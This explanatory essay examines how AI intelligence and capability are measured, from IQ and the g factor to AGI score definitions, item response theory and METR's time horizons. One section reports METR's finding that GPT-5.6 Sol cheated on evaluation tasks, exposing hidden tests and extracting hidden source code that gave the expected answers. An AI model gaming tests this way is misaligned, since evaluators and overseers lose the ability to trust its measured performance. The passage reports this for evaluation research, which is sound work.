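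In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and three co-authors go further and want to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this if it can learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills, and they reject Chollet's use of human performance as the benchmark.

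They base their case on the claim that evolution specialised people for survival and that people can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. He seems brilliant because other people are worse at chess, but programs that are not especially hard to write can easily beat him.

The paper also reports a reply by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which Elon Musk endorsed. Hassabis argued that the critics had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that people never have enough of these and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

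Much of this dispute is about the word "general". In Hassabis's sense, generality is all or nothing, so if people already have it, a machine can't be more general, though it could be faster or have more memory. In LeCun's sense, time and memory count, so a machine with more of both could be more general than any person. The argument that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems is weaker than it looks, because almost all possible problems have no pattern to learn, and every machine would also handle only a tiny fraction of them.

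Carlsen's defeats show that human chess is far below the best possible play, but a measure of adaptation depends on how efficiently he learned, which the defeats don't show. LeCun et al. also don't specify which tasks count as useful for their proposed measure, or whether speed refers to the time or the number of examples needed to learn. A program that plays a million games in an afternoon learns quickly in terms of time but may learn little from each game. Faster computers can keep reducing the time, but no computer can reduce the number of examples below a certain point.

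### The twenty-questions limit

Suppose that one of 2^20 (1,048,576) equally likely rules is correct, and that a learner can ask yes-or-no questions to find it. The best question splits the remaining rules in half, so 20 questions are enough.

No strategy takes fewer questions on average than halving, however intelligent the learner. A strategy that finds some rules sooner takes longer to find others. With four rules, halving always takes two questions. Guessing the rules one at a time takes one question if the first rule is correct, two if the second is, and three if either of the others is, for an average of 2.25.

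Intelligence makes a large difference below this limit. A learner that guessed the million rules one at a time would need about 524,000 questions on average. A person who needs 40 is about 13,000 times as efficient, but a perfect learner, who needs 20, is only twice as efficient as the person. The room for improvement depends on how well people do. A perfect learner would be 100 times as efficient as a person who needed 2,000 questions, but barely more efficient than one who needed 21.

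A learner could do better if it knew beforehand that some rules were more likely, but Chollet's formula would count that knowledge among its priors. The learner could also do better with more informative answers, since a reply with 1,024 equally likely outcomes gives as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. The screen in ARC-AGI-3 has 4,096 cells in up to 16 colours, so a single action can reveal a great deal.

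Players of ARC-AGI-3 face a different minimum because they also need actions to carry out the solution. The foundation estimates an "optimal playthrough" for its games, the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands them. If the baseline for a level is 40 actions and the shortest solution is 10, no player can beat the baseline by more than a factor of four. Astra halved the human number, and its successors can therefore repeat that improvement only a few times on the same games.

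### What can still grow

These limits apply to a fixed problem, and there is always a larger one. With 2^1,000 possible rules, a perfect learner needs 1,000 answers. A system could keep mastering harder problems forever while its efficiency on each stayed at the maximum. Chollet treats this kind of growth as wider scope, separate from efficiency. His formula averages over a chosen set of tasks, so adding tasks the system learns equally well wouldn't raise its score.

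Learning speed can also increase. A machine that gets its 20 answers in a second can learn 3,600 times as much in a day as one that takes an hour, although both are equally efficient by Chollet's formula. The faster machine would be far more intelligent by LeCun's measure, if that measure refers to clock time. It loses this advantage if each answer depends on an experiment that takes a week.

The number of copies is a third thing that could grow. A million copies could learn a million different subjects at once. On the problem with 2^20 rules, 20 copies could number the rules in binary and each ask about one digit of the right rule's number. They would finish in the time it takes to ask one question, but would still use 20 answers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord points out that some recent models of explosive growth describe an increase in the total amount of AI labour,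 which he calls a "labour explosion" to distinguish it from a rise in intelligence.

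## IQ and the limits of the analogy

Nobody can calculate an exact score on Legg and Hutter's measure or on Chollet's, whereas IQ tests give people actual scores. That is why writers often imagine a superintelligent machine as one with an enormous IQ, even though an IQ score expresses a rank within a human population.

### How an IQ score is made

A test publisher turns a person's answers into an IQ score roughly as follows:

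1. Count the correct answers to get a raw score.
2. Compare it with the raw scores of a sample of people of the same age, and find the share of them who scored lower.
3. Find the point on a normal (bell-shaped) curve that has the same share below it. The curve has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, which measures spread, of 15.

Suppose a 30-year-old answers 42 of 60 questions correctly and beats 84 percent of a sample of people the same age. On a normal curve, that is one standard deviation above the mean, which is an IQ of 115. A ten-year-old with the same 42 correct answers might beat 99.9 percent of other ten-year-olds and get an IQ of 146. A machine has no age group, so anyone who gives it an IQ has to choose which age group to compare it with.

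The third step also guarantees that IQ scores form a bell curve, even if the raw scores are lopsided. The curve is therefore no evidence about how ability itself is distributed.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
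| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion |

About eight billion people are alive, so an IQ of 195 corresponds to the highest rank in the world, and a higher score doesn't correspond to any rank among living people. This limit comes from the size of the population, not from how intelligent a person could be. In a world of 800 million people, the top rank would correspond to an IQ of about 189, even if the top-ranked person were exactly as able.

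IQ scores become unreliable well below 195. A sample of 2,000 people would contain only two or three who score above 145, which is too few to rank anyone above that level with confidence.

### IQs of 6,455 and 1,000

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that if someone somehow established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. IQ scores are informative because researchers know how they correlate with practical outcomes. People with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel at school and in demanding jobs, but no such data exist for 6,455. Bostrom adds that the AI might not even have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, because it could be a set of special-purpose algorithms for solving test questions.

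An IQ of 6,455 is about 424 standard deviations above the mean. As a rank, it would mean one person in a population whose size is a number about 39,000 digits long. No ordinary test could produce such a score. If a perfect raw score corresponds to an IQ of 160, a machine that answers every question correctly gets 160, even if it could have answered much harder ones.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a similar point about scores in the normal range, arguing that excellent performance on an IQ test doesn't justify assuming an AI has broad abilities beyond such tests. It also argues that odd errors don't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

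The physicist Stephen Hsu argues in *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (Nautilus, 2014) that thousands of genetic variants, perhaps 10,000, each have a small effect on cognitive ability. If someone could edit a human genome to include the favourable version of every variant, the resulting person might be about 100 standard deviations above average.

The arithmetic is like that of tossing 10,000 coins. The average number of heads is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above average. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, that is 1,500 points above the average IQ. Hsu gives a rougher figure, IQs "of order 1,000", and says it is "not at all clear" that IQ scores mean anything in this range.

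He is confident of a weaker claim, that such a person would be far more able than any of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. On the normal curve, the best of 100 billion would have an IQ of about 201, so the hundreds of points above that don't correspond to any rank a human has held. They are a count of genetic variants converted into IQ points, and the count predicts ability only if the variants' effects keep adding up far beyond the range in which anyone has observed them.

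Hsu supports this with examples from farming. Breeders have shifted some plant and animal populations by as much as 30 standard deviations, and broiler chickens are more than four times as large as in 1957. This is good evidence that selection can push a trait far outside its original range. But a farmer can weigh a chicken in grams, regardless of what other chickens weigh. IQ has no such unit, so nobody can convert 100 standard deviations into an amount of intelligence.

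### The Flynn effect

Raw scores on intelligence tests have risen over the last century or so, in some cases by the equivalent of two standard deviations. Researchers call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. The average IQ has still stayed at about 100, because test publishers periodically test a new sample and set its average to 100. After a rise of two standard deviations, a raw score that gave an IQ of 100 under the old norms would give 70 under the new ones.

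The meaning of the rise in IQ scores is less clear. Hsu attributes it to better conditions, since the average American adult in 1900 had only about seven years of schooling. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reports the more sceptical view that IQ scores cannot accurately reflect intelligence, because people don't notice such large differences between generations.

On either view, average IQ cannot record growth. Average height also rose by almost two standard deviations as diets improved, but the centimetre has not changed length in a century, so height records show the increase. If engineers scored each generation of machines against its own members, the average machine would always have an IQ of 100, even during an intelligence explosion.

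New norms can also change the size of an IQ point. Suppose a sample has an average raw score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A raw score of 80 is three standard deviations above average, which gives an IQ of 145. If a later sample has the same average but a standard deviation of 5, the same answers give an IQ of 190, because 80 is now six standard deviations above average.

### The general factor in people

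Bostrom's machine that solves test questions and does little else sounds strange because people are rarely like that. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this in 1904 and proposed that a single general ability explained it. The general factor, or g, is the statistical summary of the pattern. Researchers extract it with factor analysis, a family of methods of which the following is a simple version:

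1. Give many people many tests, and rescale each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests on which people differ most. Each person's value on this sum is their g score.
4. Calculate the share of all the variation in scores that this one sum accounts for.

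If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, the general factor accounts for 46 percent of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the figure is typically 40 to 60 percent in human data, and that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95.

The g factor predicts achievement even among people with high IQ scores, at least up to the levels that researchers have studied. In his Nautilus article, Hsu describes a study that followed mathematically gifted children into middle age. All of them had scored in the top 1 percent on a test that correlates highly with g. The highest-scoring fifth were 18 times as likely as the lowest-scoring fifth to earn a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and six times as likely to hold a patent.

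But g need not be an amount of something inside each person's mind. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 skills, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A general factor would then account for 55 percent of the variation in scores across ten such tests, well within the range found in real data, even though no general ability exists in this example.

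The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of this kind in 1916. Another explanation is that abilities help one another develop, as when a child who reads well finds it easier to learn history. Other researchers identify g with something in the brain, such as processing speed or a particular network. Krakauer therefore separates "psychometric g", a well-established statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a single capacity that would cause it. The correlations alone can't show whether psychological g exists.

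For claims about growth, it matters more that g describes differences between people. In a population of identical clones, scores would not differ, so there would be no general factor, however intelligent the clones were. If everyone's raw scores doubled, the rescaling in the first step would remove the change, and every g score would stay the same.

### The general factor in AI models

Krakauer applied the same method to AI models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. He collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

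The general factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation, far more than in people. Part of that figure reflects release dates, because later models tend to beat earlier ones on every benchmark. Similarly, if psychologists tested children aged 5 to 15 together and ignored their ages, all the tests would correlate strongly, because older children do better at almost everything. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the figure fell to 77 percent, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which he cites, found 66 percent across 591 models.

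The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop in the share of variation among models that the general factor accounts for. On the five core benchmarks, that share was 92 percent for models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77 percent for those released from April to September 2024. He attributes the drop to companies specialising their models in different ways. Each figure comes from only seven models, so the drop could easily depend on which ones happened to have complete data. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell further to 64 percent for models released after September 2024, but there are only four of these, and Krakauer says the result cannot be tested statistically.

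Average performance on the core benchmarks rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two larger groups, while the general factor weakened and the models became less alike. We therefore cannot infer high ability from a strong general factor, or slowing progress from a weakening one.

Krakauer also argues that models trade some abilities off against others, because most of the benchmarks correlate negatively once he removes the general factor. The average correlation is then −0.24. But the general factor gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so the remainders must add up to roughly zero for each model. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary about equally must have an average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not the models face any trade-off. The individual pairs are more informative, and competition mathematics and graduate science still correlate positively, as do arithmetic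 and programming.

He does give each model a general-factor score, from 0 for the weakest of the 19 to 100 for the strongest. GPT-4 scores 58 and OpenAI's o1-preview scores 100. If a new model were twice as far above the weakest as o1-preview is, it would score 100 and o1-preview would drop to 50, assuming the weights stayed the same. Like an IQ, each score is a position within a group.

### A human test battery for machines

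Another approach is to keep the psychologists' list of abilities and drop the ranking. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which came out of a century of factor analysis and arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

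"A Definition of AGI" scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 percent means AGI. It divides the points for each ability among narrower ones. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
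| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Unlike an IQ score, this total doesn't depend on how other test-takers perform, so it can record progress. But it gives as much weight to hearing as to reasoning. Vision and hearing account for 10 points of GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4. Speed also earns points in its own right, contrary to Chalmers's stipulation.

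Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a simple average lets strengths compensate for severe weaknesses. GPT-5 scores above the halfway mark although it gets nothing for storing new long-term memories. Fourati replaces the simple average with a family of averages:

AGI_p = (average of s^p)^(1/p)

Here s is the score on each ability and p sets how much a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses its limit there, which is the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores). The final score averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7 percent and GPT-5 gets 24 percent.

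A weak point such as poor memory can hold back a system that is strong in other ways. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserved more of its reasoning. This result also shows that software around a model can sometimes make up for what the model lacks.

But Fourati's formula is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. A score of exactly zero would reduce some of the averages to zero, so he replaces it with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5 scored 1 percent on memory storage instead of 0, its overall score would jump from 24 to about 36 percent, while its ordinary average would rise by only a tenth of a point. Anyone tracking the stricter score could mistake a trivial improvement in memory for a large gain in general intelligence.

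Neither version can measure ability above that of a well-educated adult, because both have a ceiling of 100 percent. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so a successor that solved famous open problems would score no higher there. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this ceiling because they wanted to define human-level AI, and they left out any superhuman combination of experts' skills.

A score below 100 percent doesn't show that a system is below human level in the ways that matter for an intelligence explosion. If a machine designed AI systems better than any person but was deaf, its score could not exceed 90 percent, but it could still begin the process that Good described.

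### The village idiot and Einstein

People may expect too little of machines because they judge intelligence by the differences between humans. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument with two diagrams in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. The first shows intelligence as it looks in everyday life, on a line from "Village Idiot" to "Einstein". The second is a much longer line, on which a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end.

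If the longer line is right, a machine that improves at a steady rate might take decades to get from the mouse to the village idiot, but then soon pass Einstein. To people, this would look like a sudden leap. IQ scores could also hide earlier progress. *On the universal definition of intelligence* notes that raising an AI's IQ from 50 to 55 might be a significant improvement, even though it looks small on a human scale.

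The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". A forum commenter, bob unwin9, replied that both men learned the complicated grammar of their native language as children without explicit teaching, understand other people's beliefs and desires, and know roughly how physical objects behave.

Einstein is close to the village idiot by this list, but far from him by other measures. Hsu describes how the Soviet physicist Lev Landau ranked theorists on a scale from 1 to 5, where each additional point meant a tenth of the impact. Landau put Einstein at 0.5, which implies about 30,000 times the impact of a theorist at 5, who would still be a professional physicist. The village idiot wouldn't be on the scale. So whether the human range is narrow depends on whether we count people's abilities or measure what they achieve with them.

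Yudkowsky's diagram also requires that all minds belong on one line. This is plausible for a mouse, a chimp and a human, since the human outperforms the others at most intellectual tasks. It is less plausible for GPT-5, which has full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that there is any coherent concept of superintelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who debated him, accepts the concept with a qualification. He can't give necessary and sufficient conditions for superintelligence, but says an AI could do things that would convince him it had been achieved. His position requires only that some machines clearly rank above all humans, even if many others can't be ranked.

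The diagram's most important feature is the long stretch to the right of Einstein, but Yudkowsky's comparison with mice and chimps doesn't establish its length. IQ doesn't either, because it only ranks people against each other. The highest-ranked person alive would score about 195 whether or not they were near the limit of what any mind could do.

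## Capability as success on tasks

A researcher can ask what a machine can do instead of where it falls on a line from mouse to Einstein. People can test the claim "this program fixes bugs that take a professional two hours" without agreeing on whether the program is intelligent. Many researchers now prefer such claims, and some think the older question has no settled answer.

### A contested concept

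*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) resembles what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. People never stop disagreeing about such concepts, because the words for them both describe and praise. For example, two critics can agree on every fact about a painting and still disagree about whether it is art.

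The paper applies several definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychologists' lists of abilities or on efficient learning. Definitions based on replacing workers were inconclusive without data on jobs. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the details are open to dispute. But better evidence about the systems would not remove the disagreement, because the definitions count different achievements.

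*The Relativity of AGI* argues that a claim to have built AGI is undefined, and so neither true nor false, until someone specifies the mix of tasks, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. The paper rejects "human-level" as a definition because people differ enormously and no standard list of human tasks exists.

The paper also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. Suppose AGI requires success on 90 percent of tasks, and a system succeeds on exactly 90 percent. If the mix shifts by a tenth of a percentage point towards tasks that the system fails, it no longer qualifies. This is a problem for anyone who wants a yes-or-no verdict, but it matters less for tracking growth, because the success rate has fallen by only a tenth of a point.

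In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models on the ARC puzzles and on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They found that a higher ARC score did not reliably go with a higher LMArena score. They would drop "intelligence" from evaluation and instead measure how widely and reliably a model succeeds on tasks.

### The parts of a capability claim

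A capability is what a system can reliably do on a stated set of tasks with stated resources. The claim "This AI is as good as a human translator" leaves most of that out. The table shows one way to complete the claim.

| Part | A completed version of the claim |
|---|---|
| Task set | 200 German contracts, drawn at random from a law firm's files |
| Resources | One hour and $5 of computing per contract, with a dictionary and no human help |
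| Success criterion | Two lawyers find no error that changes the meaning |
| Reliability | 95 percent of the contracts |
| Human comparison | Professional translators, given the same hour, succeed on 93 percent |

Changing any row can alter or even reverse the result. The translators might beat the AI if everyone had a day per contract, and the AI's lead might grow if it were compared with bilingual students instead. A claim that the AI has improved requires the first three rows to be the same in both tests, so that only its success rate can change.

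Evaluators observe a system's performance, which can differ from its capability. GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, greatly understated what the model could do with a better harness. Performance can also overstate capability, as when a model has seen the answers in training.

A model may also refuse a task it can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to both the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably so that it would not mistake refusals for inability.

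*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes capability from power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people hardly differ biologically from their distant ancestors, the essay points out, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools. Similarly, a system that designs excellent drugs has little power over disease if nobody lets it use a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can become far more capable than trained people in some areas, such as forecasting and persuasion.

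*Levels of AGI*, a scheme from Google DeepMind, fills in some of the five parts. It grades depth of performance separately from breadth, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" and "Virtuoso" mean the 90th and 99th percentiles, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. According to Aguilera Briones, the scheme placed the leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and no public system had reached "Competent AGI". Because the levels are based on human ranks, a general system that outperforms everyone is already at the top, and the scheme cannot measure how far it exceeds human performance.

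### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The simplest measure of capability is the share of tasks that a system completes, but this share does not show which tasks the system can do. Suppose tasks have difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10. System A solves every task below 5 and none above, while system B solves half the tasks at every level. Both complete 50 percent of the tasks, but only B solves any of difficulty 9.

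Dhar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to plot success against difficulty and look at the shape of the curve. They define generality as 1 divided by the spread of the curve. A scores twice as high as B because A's successes are all at the easier end. Generality therefore cannot serve as a measure of growth. A system that solved everything up to difficulty 10 would get only about a third of A's score, because its successes are more spread out.

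Psychologists have a more useful tool, called item response theory. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains that psychologists developed it to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. A common version gives the chance of success as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the ability of the person or system, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how steeply success rises with ability. With a = 1, the chances are:

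| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so a researcher estimates them together:

1. Collect the scores of many systems on many tests. Some scores can be missing.
2. Guess every ability, difficulty and steepness, and calculate the scores that these guesses predict.
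3. Adjust the guesses until the predictions match the real scores as closely as possible.
4. Choose a zero and a unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the data cannot settle this.

The method can compare systems that never took the same test. Suppose system X gets 50 percent on an old test, and we set both its ability and the test's difficulty at 0. System Y gets 88 percent on the old test, so its ability is 2. Y gets 12 percent on a new test, so the new test's difficulty is 4. System Z gets 50 percent on the new test, so its ability is also 4, and it would probably get 98 percent on the old one.

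The estimate of Z's ability depends entirely on Y here. If Y's developer had trained it on material resembling the new test and Y had scored 27 percent, the test would seem to have a difficulty of 3, and Z's estimated ability would fall to 3 even though Z hadn't changed. When many systems have taken many of the same tests, one distorted score affects the estimates less.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Single benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years, so none can track progress for long. Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. If the curve is steep, a small gain on the index raises the benchmark score a lot, and models will soon score near its maximum. A benchmark with a shallower curve can distinguish models over a wider range of the index.

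In Epoch's data, GPT-5 mini has an index value of about 142. It scores 78 percent on a set of mock competition problems and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. GPT-5 nano, about three points lower on the index, scores 8 percent on FrontierMath.

The index lets people make claims about growth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the index to compare growth before and after October 2025. Anthropic's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Changing the scale's zero or unit would not affect this ratio, but stretching one end of the scale more than the other could.

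Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* notes that ability in an item response model can in theory take any value from minus to plus infinity, although values between −3 and 3 are usual in practice. Unbounded growth is therefore possible on this measure, unlike on Legg and Hutter's. But if a system gets 100 percent on every benchmark, a higher ability always fits its scores slightly better, so the best estimate is infinite. The system might still fail at slightly harder tasks that the benchmarks don't include.

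The model also assumes that one number is enough to describe a system's capability. If one system is better at mathematics and another at law, the index still ranks one above the other, and the order depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes.

### METR's time horizon

An index value of 142 means little to anyone who doesn't know the index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR researchers, proposed a measure in a familiar unit. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

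1. Pay professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.
2. Run the model six times on each task, with tools and a limit on time and computing.
3. Check the runs for cheating.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
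5. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. For the 80 percent horizon, find where it crosses 80.

The curve is an item response curve in which people's working times supply the difficulty. Because the method uses logarithms, each doubling of task length counts as an equal step. Suppose the fitted curve for some model is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6d)), where d is the number of doublings by which a task is shorter than two hours:

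| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

This model has a 50 percent horizon of two hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 24 minutes. Someone who needs reliable work will care more about the 80 percent horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR says that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

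A long task must also be a single connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them and finish in an hour.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for five models:

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
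| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and left few failures from which to judge its limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. This limit on measurement is not evidence of a limit on the models' capability.

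Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays third-hand figures from a report by The Information, which said that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

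METR compared several growth curves on models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR did not fit an S-shaped curve, because its early part looks exponential and small changes in the data would greatly shift the estimated ceiling. The comparison therefore gave no evidence of singular growth and left open whether a ceiling existed.

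### Scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

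The model's horizon depends on how METR scores these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

When a model cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so scoring the run as either a failure or a success means assuming an answer. Leaving these runs out avoids the assumption but removes all the data for several of the long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

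METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend. The first and last figures could lead a reader to believe either that the model had stayed near Claude Opus 4.6 or that it had improved on it more than twentyfold.

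### The choice of tasks

A time horizon describes performance on METR's tasks, and a different set of tasks would give a different number. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set and about three hours after METR enlarged the set and corrected its analysis. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models when it changed the tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

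Those changes were modest, though. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) also covered other domains, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but horizons of very different lengths. METR expects that horizons across all economically valuable work would differ by several orders of magnitude. The claim that "AI has a horizon of 12 hours" is therefore badly incomplete unless it specifies the tasks, though horizons have been growing exponentially on more than one set of tasks.

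Nearly all these tasks have answers that a computer can check, and this problem is harder to fix. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: they involve no other people or AI agents, they rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. He also thinks the human comparison group is too small and unrepresentative.

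Automatic checking especially affects measurements of growth, because developers can train models by rewarding answers that a checker accepts. Progress on checkable tasks is therefore likely to overstate progress on other tasks. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

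Data from real research work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. If success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, the agents would complete half of the tasks that take a person about two hours. The working week that Faisal relays is nearly 20 times as long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

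Part of the gap may come from whose working time is counted. METR's professionals see each task for the first time, so they need longer than someone who knows the project. A job that takes them a day might take whoever wrote the code an hour. If OpenAI's estimates assume people who know the project, two hours in those estimates could correspond to much longer on METR's scale. But METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests, so this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

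Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. One could argue for reporting several capabilities separately, which item response models and time horizons both allow. A single number remains useful for tracking one kind of work over time, but it is misleading when people use it to predict success at another kind.

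### Human time as a measure of difficulty

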